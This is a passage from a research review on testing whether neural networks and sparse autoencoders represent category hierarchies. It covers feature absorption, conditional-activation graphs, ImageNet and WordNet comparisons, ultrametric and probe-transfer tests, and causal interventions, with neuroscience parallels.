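In the second SAE, the dog feature's decoder direction is *dog* plus *animal*, so the animal feature isn't needed for dogs. The animal feature's encoder subtracts any evidence of a dog, which keeps the feature at zero for dogs. The total strength falls from 70 to 50, so training favours this SAE. Many SAEs fix every decoder direction at length 1. The dog feature would then need a strength of 1.41, but the total would still be only about 58. A researcher who looked only at the second SAE's animal feature might conclude that the network doesn't represent dogs as animals, even though it does.

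Chanin and colleagues found a real case of absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. One SAE feature was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead. The model could spell the word, and a linear probe could read its first letter from the activations. Switching off the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other feature. When the researchers first removed the part of the feature that lay along the probe's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the "short" feature represented the word's first letter in place of the S feature. The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs.

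Absorption can also be incomplete. Grandien and colleagues distinguish hard absorption, in which an active child feature switches its parent off, from soft absorption, in which both are active but the parent is weaker when the child is stronger. Suppose the dog feature's decoder direction contains half of the *animal* direction, and every dog picture needs an *animal* component of 1. If the dog feature has a strength of 0.4, it supplies 0.2 and the animal feature supplies the other 0.8. If the dog feature has a strength of 1.6, it supplies 0.8 and the animal feature supplies only 0.2. A test that checks only whether both features are active would miss soft absorption.

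### Whether larger SAEs recover the parent

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that absorption is not inevitable. They consider a network with directions for *pet*, *dog* and *cat*. An SAE with room for only one feature learns something close to *pet*. With room for two, it learns *pet plus dog* and *pet plus cat*, so no single feature is active for all pets. With room for three, it can learn all three separately if the limit on active features allows *pet* and *dog* to be active together, because leaving out *pet* then has no benefit.

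Researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of nine sizes on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The table shows how often the best feature for words starting with "a" was active, by the word's second letter.

| Features in the SAE | Active features allowed | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
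| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The parent feature broke up in the medium-sized SAE and returned in the largest. The largest SAE could also use four times as many features at once, which seems to have mattered more than its size. When the researchers let the smaller SAEs use that many features at once, the parent feature no longer broke up in the medium-sized one.

Chanin and colleagues were more pessimistic, concluding that changing an SAE's size or sparsity is not enough to prevent absorption. In their experiments, SAEs with more active features missed fewer words but produced more false alarms. The two groups studied different kinds of model, which may explain part of the disagreement. Absorption is probably avoidable in some settings, but researchers should expect it in most SAEs now in use.

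### Graphs built from conditional activation

Most SAEs produce a list of features, not a hierarchy, so researchers have to work out which features are parents. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, use the strength-weighted probability that one feature is active when another is:

C(parent given child) = child's total strength where both are active / child's total strength everywhere

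Suppose a dog feature is active on four pictures, with strengths 5, 3, 1 and 1, and an animal feature is active on the first three. The score for *animal* given *dog* is 9/10, or 0.9. If the animal feature has a strength of 2 on those three pictures and on six pictures of other animals, the score for *dog* given *animal* is 6/18, or 0.33. With a threshold of 0.9, the graph gets an arrow from *animal* to *dog* and none in the other direction. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would remove the arrow. Counting pictures without weighting them by strength would also remove it, because the score for *animal* given *dog* would fall to 3/4, or 0.75.

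Unlike a distance, this score can indicate which feature is broader, but it can't distinguish "is a kind of" from other relations. If most photographs of cows show fields, *field* becomes a parent of *cow*. Wittenmayer and colleagues reduce this risk by calculating scores for small patches of each picture. This still doesn't separate parts of a thing from kinds of it, and the researchers deliberately count both a tail and a golden retriever as children of *dog*.

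A language model also looked at the examples that most strongly activated each feature in 1,000 pairs of linked features, and judged which feature was the parent. It found a consistent concept in both features in 727 pairs. Only 376 of these had a clear parent, and the model's choice matched the graph in 300. That is 80% of the pairs with a clear parent, but only 30% of all the pairs tested.

Grandien and colleagues built their graphs in the same way, with a threshold of 0.9 and several rounds of pruning. They left out features that were active on fewer than 20 of 500,000 pictures, because their scores would be unreliable. They removed top-level features with fewer than five descendants, and any feature whose children made up at least 5% of the dictionary, since these tend to be active on almost everything. They also deleted shortcuts, such as an arrow from *animal* to *poodle* when the graph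 already links *animal* to *dog* and *dog* to *poodle*.

Changing the threshold altered the size of the graphs but hardly affected how the SAEs compared with one another. But the threshold hides hard absorption. If the dog feature always switches the animal feature off, their score is 0 and the graph has no arrow between them, so the arrows that remain will look free of hard absorption.

### Seven requirements for a feature hierarchy

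Grandien and colleagues set out seven requirements and a way to measure each without human labels. They compared pictures by the similarity of their activation vectors in the original network.

| Requirement | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | How similar the pictures that activate a feature are |
| Hierarchical abstractness | How often a parent's pictures are more varied than its child's |
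| Sibling similarity | How similar the pictures for a parent's different children are |
| Activation implication | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| Activation dominance | How often the parent is at least as strong as the child when both are active |
| Frequent refinement | How often an active parent has at least one active child |
| Conditional correlation | Whether the parent's strength rises with that of its strongest child |

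Low scores on activation implication indicate hard absorption, and low scores on activation dominance and conditional correlation indicate soft absorption. Neither activation dominance nor conditional correlation has to hold for every picture. A network's confidence that a picture shows an egg may reasonably be higher than its confidence that the egg came from a chicken.

They compared six kinds of SAE on three image encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 (trained on images without captions) and Gemma-4 E2B (a language model that accepts images). The table gives the results for CLIP. Each SAE had about 6,140 features, and the counts are averages over three training runs.

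| SAE | Design | Features in the graph | At the third level or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the 64 strongest features | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | Gives groups of features different sparsity penalties | 974 | 3 |
| ArchMSAE | Rebuilds the vector from the first 96 features alone, then from larger and larger sets | 1,012 | 2 |
| ActMSAE | Rebuilds the vector from the 64 strongest features, then from the 128 strongest, and so on | 3,341 | 1,147 |
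| MP-SAE | Chooses features one at a time to explain what is left over | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | Has 361 parents with 16 children each | 6,137 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies had only about two levels. The TopK SAE, which isn't specifically designed for hierarchy, produced sensible groups in which parent features were broader than their children. But parent and child strengths were inconsistent, and an active parent often had no active child.

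ActMSAE was the main exception to the two-level pattern. Its training also rewards good reconstruction with many active features, which probably reduces the pressure to leave parents out. However, its features became clearly more specific between the first and second levels, but hardly at all in the extra levels below. For about 1,700 features, more than half of the pictures that activated either the feature or its closest sibling activated both, so some of the depth may come from near-duplicates.

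H-SAE had the opposite problem. Its design allows a child to be active only when its parent is, so it automatically satisfies activation implication. But its abstractness score was close to zero, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. Its parents were usually more specific than its children, because many of the children represented nothing coherent. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either. ImageNet's class hierarchy scored 0.94 on the same measure, so the measure can detect a correct order.

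The comparison slightly favours the other SAEs because a parent found through conditional activation is usually active on more pictures than its child, and a larger set of pictures tends to be more varied. Even with this advantage, ArchMSAE's abstractness score was only about chance level. H-SAE is good evidence that features can be perfectly nested in their activity without forming a hierarchy of meanings.

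Even a graph that met all seven requirements might not be a category hierarchy in Rosch's sense. The requirements allow *tennis racket* to fall under *tennis*, although a racket is not a kind of tennis. In one ActMSAE graph, *bird* led to *chicken*, which led to roosters, hens and eggs. Angels also appeared under *bird*, probably because of their wings.

Every design that produced a graph had many groups in which the parent became weaker as its children became stronger, a problem called soft absorption.

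### The ImageNet test

SAE features can also be compared with an existing hierarchy. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Olson, Hinck and colleagues used WordNet, which includes ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on each of DINOv2's 40 layers, using the class token, a vector that summarises the whole picture.

For each feature, they listed the classes that activated it and found the narrowest WordNet category containing all of them. They then calculated its coverage:

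coverage = number of classes that activate the feature / number of ImageNet classes in that category

One feature in layer 24 responded to seven bird species. ImageNet has 59 bird classes, so its coverage was 7/59, or 0.12. A single unrelated class can lower coverage sharply. A feature that responded to all 59 bird classes and the tractor class would score about 0.06, because the narrowest category containing birds and tractors includes nearly everything in ImageNet.

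Most of the active features in layer 24 responded either to a single class or to many unrelated ones. By layer 36, 90 features responded to more than one class and had a coverage of 1, including features for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. The paper's discussion states that alignment is better in early layers, but its results suggest that it is better in later ones.

These 90 features are unlikely to be due to chance. A tree with 1,000 classes at the bottom can contain at most 500 complete groups of two, out of 499,500 possible pairs. If all 12,288 features responded to random pairs of classes, at most about 12 would have full coverage, and complete larger groups would be even rarer.

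Visual similarity is a much more plausible explanation. ImageNet has only two classes of whale, orcas and grey whales, so a feature for large dark shapes in water could have full coverage. Olson and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer and confirmed that later layers contained more information about the classes. They did not compare the features with an untrained network's features, or use a shuffled hierarchy that kept similar-looking classes together. Full coverage also concerns only one category at a time, while evidence of nesting would require features for grey whales, whales and mammals to all be active on the same picture of a grey whale.

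Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used stronger controls in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, though they tested individual attributes and not a hierarchy. They compared SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2 with untrained SAEs, and made pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly was plain or striped. Larger SAEs matched human labels better, but the features that matched tended to respond less reliably when the attribute changed. A similar test of the whale feature would replace the whale with a shark of similar size and colour and leave the water unchanged.

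### Whether a flaw belongs to the model or the SAE

Absorption is the clearest case of a flaw in the SAE rather than the model, because the model can still represent the information that the feature misses, as it did with "short".

Grandien and colleagues also attribute the problems they found mainly to SAE training, because the results were similar for all three encoders. Their comparison of different SAEs on CLIP is even better evidence, because the graphs ranged from empty to thousands of features although CLIP's activations were the same. MP-SAE produced the empty graph even though it reconstructed those activations more accurately than any of the other SAEs. The number of levels in a graph is therefore poor evidence of the number of levels in the network.

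An SAE's size also affects which features it finds. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because it can then represent each object with one active feature instead of two. Neither set is the correct one, but the larger SAE would have no single feature for *blue*.

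They tested this on GPT-2 Small by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Some of these parts are categories that include Einstein, so this method may recover parents that a narrower feature has absorbed. But the last part concerns spelling, and the method doesn't distinguish broader categories from other parts. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for the asymmetry that absorption causes, in which the child's decoder direction contains the parent and the parent's encoder subtracts the child. This could reveal which concept includes the other, although an SAE's encoder and decoder may also differ for other reasons.

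However, Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the feature directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE they trained. This is good evidence that many features reflect something in the model. It doesn't show that the arrows between them are equally stable, because a parent feature can keep its direction but stop being active when some of its children are. An arrow that appears in SAEs of several sizes and designs is much better evidence about the network than one from a single SAE.

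Some odd groupings probably come from the model itself. In one of the CLIP graphs, a feature for *pool* had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables as its children. These look very different, but English speakers use the word "pool" for all of them, and CLIP learned from captions. Grandien and colleagues conclude that CLIP places them close together because of the shared word. If so, the SAE feature accurately reflects a grouping in the network, but it would be a mistake to read that grouping as a category hierarchy. Researchers could test this without an SAE by checking whether pictures of billiards and swimming pools are unusually close in CLIP but not in DINOv2.

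Even a faithful graph would not show whether the network uses the relation between parent and child. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined this question in Pythia-160m, a small language model, using word families from WordNet. The paper uses "absorption" for a different fault, in which features for apples, bananas and pears merge into one *fruit* direction. Its theory predicts when merging reduces an SAE's loss, and the differences between families in real SAEs followed the predicted order. This result did not hold for groups of randomly chosen siblings, so it depended on real word families.

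Adding a family's parent direction to the model's activations made words for the parent category more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely. Random directions had much smaller effects. However, adding a child's direction had the same median effect on the parent category's words as adding the parent's direction. The model therefore responds to something that the whole family shares, but the experiment provides no evidence that the model uses a separate representation of the parent.

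## A sequence of tests for a claimed hierarchy, with a worked example

Most of the evidence in the nine cases so far, like the steering result in Pythia-160m, fits both a hierarchy and a simpler explanation. For each case, the table gives the main rival explanation and the test that best distinguished it from the claim.

| Case | Claim | Measurement | Rival explanation | Most informative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
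| Fusiform face area | The region is specialised for faces | Average response to a few categories | A graded preference for face-like things | Responses to 720 concepts, which showed no step |
| Haxby's patterns | Weak responses are part of the code for objects | Decoding from voxels | The brain doesn't use the decoded information | Stimulating or inactivating one site |
| 92 pictures | IT has an animate group with faces and bodies inside it | RDMs and cluster trees | A gradient of animacy | Animals of intermediate animacy |
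| Matching RDMs | Two systems represent the same properties | Correlation between RDMs | Different properties with similar distances | Moving or removing the suspected property |
| Animals and lookalikes | Ventral cortex represents animacy | fMRI patterns | Animal-like appearance | Snakes and ropes, cows and cow-shaped mugs |
| Units in vision networks | The network uses category-selective units to recognise that category | Localiser, then switching units off | The units detect a shared visual feature | None yet: switching units off showed use, but not what they detect |
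| Language-model geometry | Right angles reflect a hierarchy | Cosines between category vectors | Averaging or word co-occurrence | Independent word samples, which ruled out averaging alone |
| Mathematical concepts | Concept vectors reflect which concept includes another | Scores of texts on concept vectors | Texts on related concepts share vocabulary | Comparing pairs at equal distances and in both orders |
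| SAE features | The network has a hierarchy of features | How often features are active together | SAE training produced the hierarchy | Training different SAEs on the same activations |

In most rows, the rival explanation is a property that varies with the category, such as animal-like appearance or shared vocabulary. More data of the same kind would not have ruled it out. Researchers made progress by choosing new stimuli or comparisons for which the two explanations predicted different results.

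The same result can mean different things in a brain and in an artificial network. If a probe fails on fMRI data, single neurons may still carry the information, because each voxel averages over many of them. If a well-trained linear probe fails on a network's complete activation vector, the information is probably not there in linear form. Researchers can also compare a network with an untrained copy or with one trained on different data, but neither baseline exists for an adult brain. Language models need a control that macaques don't, because their training text includes many statements that dogs are animals, so a model may give the right answer without using a hierarchy.

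### Two representations with the same tree

Suppose a network responds to a large animal (an elephant), a small animal (a mouse), a large artefact (a lorry) and a small artefact (a cup). The table gives the average activations for each in two possible representations.

| Item | A: category | A: size | B: category | B: animal size | B: artefact size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
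| Mouse | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Lorry | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cup | 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |

In A, animals and artefacts share one size axis, so category and size are crossed, like the rows and columns of a grid. In B, each category has its own size axis, so the distinction between elephant and mouse is nested within *animal*.

In both representations, the squared distance between the two animals is 1, and so is the squared distance between the two artefacts. In A, the squared distance from the elephant is 2² = 4 to the lorry and 2² + 1² = 5 to the cup. In B, the squared distance from either animal to either artefact is 2² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 4.5.

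Average-linkage clustering joins the two animals, and the two artefacts, at a height of 1. It then joins the pairs at the average of the four distances between them, which is (4 + 4 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 4.5 in A and 4.5 in B. The trees are identical, including the heights of their links. With ordinary distances instead of squared ones, the last link would be at 2.118 in A and 2.121 in B, a difference too small to see in a diagram.

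The order of the levels in A's tree also depends on how strongly the network represents each feature. If the difference in size were three times as large, the elephant would be closer to the lorry (4) than to the mouse (9), and the top split would separate large things from small ones. Networks often represent some features much more strongly than others, so the top split of a tree is poor evidence of which distinction is more general.

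### The ultrametric condition

The individual distances still contain the difference that averaging removed. In a strict hierarchy, the distance between two items depends only on how far up the tree their branches meet, so the two largest distances among any three items must be equal (the ultrametric condition). For the elephant, mouse and lorry, the squared distances are 1, 4.5 and 4.5 in B, which meets the condition, but 1, 4 and 5 in A, which does not. The other three triples give the same numbers.

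Researchers can also test the condition using only the order of the distances. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (Victor, Aguilar and Waraich, 2023) develops such a test for experiments in which people say which of two things is more like a third. Asked whether the elephant or the mouse is more like the lorry, people would choose each equally often if their judgments followed B, and would choose the elephant more often if they followed A. The test doesn't depend on how people turn distances into choices, as long as they tend to choose the closer item.

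Real hierarchies may not meet the condition exactly. A penguin, for example, might be unusually far from everything, including other birds. An additive tree allows for this by giving items branches of different lengths. To test whether four items fit an additive tree, researchers can divide them into two pairs in each of the three possible ways and, each time, add the two distances within the pairs. The two largest sums must be equal. With squared distances, the sums are 2, 9 and 9 in B but 2, 8 and 10 in A, so A fails this looser test too. However, Victor and his colleagues point out that a one-dimensional scale is a special case of an additive tree. A smooth gradient could therefore pass, so this test can't replace a test for a category boundary.

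### Whether a probe transfers between categories

In A, a probe trained to separate the elephant from the mouse learns the size axis, which also separates the lorry from the cup. In B, the probe learns the animal size axis. The lorry and the cup both score 0 on that axis, so the probe performs at chance on them.

Many real networks will fall between these extremes. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give an approximate formula for the probe's error in the second category:

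error ≈ Φ(−(d / 2σ) × cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the two size axes, d is the distance between large and small items in the second category, σ is the noise along the probe's direction, and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x. The formula assumes that researchers reset the probe's threshold to the midpoint of the second category. The table uses d = 1 and σ = 0.25.

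| cos θ | Squared distance, same size | Squared distance, different size | Probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (representation A) | 4 | 5 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4.25 | 4.75 | 16% |
| 0 (representation B) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 50% |
| −1 | 5 | 4 | 98% |

Clustering gives the same tree for all four rows. In the last row, the categories share a size axis, but size increases in opposite directions along it, so an error rate far above 50% is also evidence of a shared axis. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) reports a real example, in which a classifier trained on the screen position of the prey a person had chosen worked in reverse for the prey they had not chosen.

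Yang and his colleagues also applied the transfer test to recordings from macaques, using pictures of objects that varied in whether they were natural and whether they had limbs. Probes for both properties transferred better in IT than in V4, an earlier area. In IT, these two properties are therefore more like A's crossed features, which is evidence against treating them as two levels of one hierarchy. Other distinctions could still be nested in IT, so this result doesn't rule out a hierarchy there.

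Stoinski and colleagues compared the brain's responses to large and small animals and objects, using fMRI data from three people. The FFA and a body-selective area responded more strongly to large animals than to small ones, while a region between them responded most strongly to small animals. This contradicts an earlier account, in which size affects responses to objects but not to animals. The difference between large and small animals remained when they used only the categories from the earlier studies, so their wider selection of animals does not explain the disagreement. The brain therefore distinguishes sizes in both categories. A size probe trained on animals and tested on objects would show how far the two size axes overlap, which these averages don't show.

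### The tests in order

The tests below start with the simplest rival explanations and end with inclusion and causal use. They cover the five claims people can mean by "represents a hierarchy."

| Test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Broad and held-out stimuli | The result disappears for kinds of item that researchers did not use to find it |
| Category boundary | Responses change smoothly from members to non-members |
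| Matched appearance or word statistics | The effect disappears when members and non-members look alike or appear in similar text |
| Untrained and shuffled baselines | An untrained network, shuffled labels or arbitrary categories score as well |
| Nesting against crossed features | The distinctions between narrower categories transfer fully to other broad categories |
| Inclusion direction | Swapping the two categories makes no difference, or only one that the breadth of the word lists explains |
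| Intervention on the parent | Unusual members do not change, or similar non-members change as much |

Researchers should hold out whole kinds of item, because new photographs of the same breeds of dog test very little. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a systematic way to do this. For example, with four kinds of animal and four kinds of artefact, a researcher would train a probe on three of each, test it on the remaining two, and repeat this for all 16 combinations. Unusually low accuracy on one combination can reveal a kind of animal that the network doesn't group with the others.

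Testing for a boundary requires intermediate cases, such as wolves for *dog* or insects for *animal*. *Hierarchical Linkage Clustering Beyond Binary Trees and Ultrametrics* (Dreveton, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to remove unsupported branches from a tree. The method keeps a group only if any two of its members are more similar to each other than either is to anything outside the group. For ten pictures evenly spaced along a line, this removes every branch, because the picture at the edge of any group is as close to its neighbour outside as to its neighbour inside. But both A and B pass, since 1 is less than 4. The method can therefore detect a false tree but can't distinguish nested features from crossed ones. One noisy distance can also make it remove a real group.

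Researchers need to check that their matched controls match. Gangloff compared texts with about the same score on word statistics and found that the language models' concept vectors could still separate the concepts, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.64. But word statistics reached 0.86 in the same comparison, so the matching had left large differences in vocabulary. Those differences could explain the whole result, so it does not show that the vectors contain more than vocabulary.

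Every test needs a strong baseline, because a weak one rules out few explanations. Stoinski and colleagues found that all 15 of the object properties they studied produced smoother maps across the cortex than shuffled ratings did. This ruled out noise as an explanation for the maps, but it could not show which property the cortex represents. Comparing *mammal* with an equally large, arbitrary list of animals is a harder test than comparing it with shuffled words.

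The ultrametric condition particularly needs a baseline, because random points come closer to meeting it as the number of dimensions grows. Murtagh (2008), in *The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data*, drew triangles between random points and counted those whose two largest angles were within 2 degrees of each other. The share that passed rose from 13% in 20 dimensions to 84% in 2,000. A language-model layer can easily have 2,000 units, so it could score high without representing a hierarchy.

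Murtagh interprets this as a sign that high-dimensional data are naturally hierarchical, but nearly all the passing triangles in 2,000 dimensions had three almost equal sides, and points that are all equally far apart form no groups. When Murtagh used two separate clusters, 42% of the triangles had two equal long sides and one short one, compared with 1% for random points. Researchers should count the triangles with one short side separately, and compare that count with the count from an untrained network that has the same number of units.

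The nesting test should use the distinctions that define the narrower categories. If a size probe transfers from animals to artefacts, size is a crossed feature, but *dog* could still be nested within *animal* through other features. Partial transfer is harder to interpret because it may depend partly on where the activations are measured. Yang and his colleagues prove that, in the simplified networks they studied, two common nonlinear functions generally make a concept's directions less parallel across contexts, so a probe may transfer better just before such a function than just after it. The proof does not cover the nonlinear function used in Gemma 4 E2B. Replacing that function with a linear one just before the measured activations raised average accuracy after transfer by about one percentage point, so any such effect in that model seems to be small.

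Word counts are a useful baseline for testing which of two categories includes the other, because they ignore word order. "Every square is a rectangle" and "every rectangle is a square" contain the same words, so a method that uses only word counts can't tell them apart. If a probe on a language model's activations can tell such sentences apart for concepts that were not in the probe's training data, it must be using information other than word counts. Containment measures on concept vectors also need a check for vector length, since they can favour one order simply because one vector is longer.

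### Interventions that should reach the children

A model that uses a hierarchy should apply what it learns about a parent category to its child categories. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested this with invented properties on four language models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. For example, they told the models that birds are "daxable" and asked whether robins are daxable. Depending on the model and the set of pairs, 79% to 90% of answers matched the taxonomy, but the models were also more likely to answer "yes" when the two categories were similar.

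Similarity and category membership usually agree, so the informative cases are those where they conflict. On a scale derived from human judgments, a bee's similarity to *bird* was 0.92 and a penguin's was 0.82. A model that relied only on this scale would be more likely to attribute the property to bees than to penguins.

Rodriguez and his colleagues then looked for the part of each model's activations that carried the relation "B is a kind of A". They trained a method to find a part that would change the answer when copied from one prompt to another. For example, copying it from a prompt about birds and robins to one about birds and orchids should change "no" to "yes". As a control, they trained the method to make the models answer with unrelated words, "chart" and "view". This worked less well, so the method could not simply produce any answer they chose.

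With the similarity scale from human judgments, the intervention had the predicted effect in 80% to 85% of ordinary cases, but in only 63% to 67% when the researchers tested just dissimilar members and similar non-members. They conclude that taxonomy and similarity are entangled in the models. The lower figures are still evidence that the models use some taxonomic information. Similarity predicts the wrong answer in these cases, so if the copied part had carried only similarity, it should have scored below 50%.

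These experiments changed the relation between two categories rather than the representation of the parent. A more direct intervention would change the model's representation of *bird* so that birds are daxable, then ask the model about robins, penguins, bees and cups. Its answers should change for robins and penguins but not for bees and cups. Researchers should also test the reverse direction by making robins daxable and asking about birds. People sometimes generalise from robins to birds, so the model may show some effect here, but it should be weaker. If it is equally strong, the model may simply be spreading the property to similar things.

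### The argument for a logic of inference

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu and colleagues, November 2026) argues for tests like these in general. It draws on the history of selective neurons, which some neuroscientists first took to explain object recognition. Researchers needed decades to separate several questions within that explanation, including what the cells respond to, whether later areas use their output, and what computation they perform. Hu and colleagues warn that researchers are repeating this history with units and features in artificial networks.

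They propose five principles. Researchers should treat their choice of what to study, such as a unit or a whole population, as a hypothesis. They should distinguish information that is present in the network from information the network uses, and evidence that a component matters from evidence of what it does. They should also work out how the components depend on one another, and check which findings hold across different conditions and networks. All of this depends on the measurement method, which can produce some of the structure researchers find.

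The principle about how components depend on one another is especially useful for testing a hierarchy. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment on mice preparing to move. When researchers briefly silenced a motor area in one hemisphere, the intact hemisphere soon restored its activity. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, activity did not recover before the movement was due. A similar comparison could test whether a network gets from *dog* to "breathes" through *animal*. Researchers would activate the dog feature twice, first with the animal feature working normally and then with it held at zero. If the dog feature no longer affects "breathes" in the second case but still makes "barks" more likely, its effect on "breathes" probably depends on *animal*. If both effects remain, the dog feature can affect "breathes" without the animal feature.

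The historical argument is good evidence that these mistakes are easy to make, but weaker evidence that a formal logic would have prevented them, because neuroscientists often needed new methods, such as fMRI and controlled stimulation, to distinguish between the explanations. The principles also don't specify how strong an effect must be or when researchers should abandon a claim. The list of failures above is more specific, but it applies only to hierarchy.

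### Whether the standard is too strict for exploratory work

Researchers who explore a network without a fixed hypothesis could object that seven tests are too many, because a real hierarchy might fail one due to noise, an unusual category or a flaw in the SAE. If the tests were independent and a real hierarchy had a 90% chance of passing each one, requiring it to pass all seven would reject 52% of real hierarchies. A false claim with a 30% chance of passing each test would pass three of them only 2.7% of the time, so a few well-chosen tests may be enough to justify further work. In practice the tests are not independent, since one confound can affect several of them.

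The history of the FFA also supports this objection. If neuroscientists had needed responses to hundreds of concepts before naming the region, they might have waited years, and others would have had no clear claim to test. But even the first study, which was exploratory, used controls to test several rival explanations on new data.

Hu and colleagues say that their principles are not a static checklist, and that one study may address only some of their questions, in any order. He and colleagues, who compared methods from neuroscience and AI, similarly suggest that each study state which level of analysis it addresses. A study of hierarchy can also run only some of the tests, as long as it limits its claims to those tests. "These SAE features are active together in a nested pattern" is a reasonable exploratory result, but "the model knows that dogs are animals" requires evidence of the direction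 of inclusion and of causal use.

Failing a test should usually narrow a claim rather than end the investigation. A network without a boundary may still have a graded preference for animals, and one without nested geometry may still represent inclusion in another form. In Gangloff's experiments, for example, language models represented membership that their concept vectors did not capture. But even exploratory work should include held-out items and shuffled labels. Both take little effort in an artificial network, and a pattern that fails either is probably not worth a more laborious intervention.
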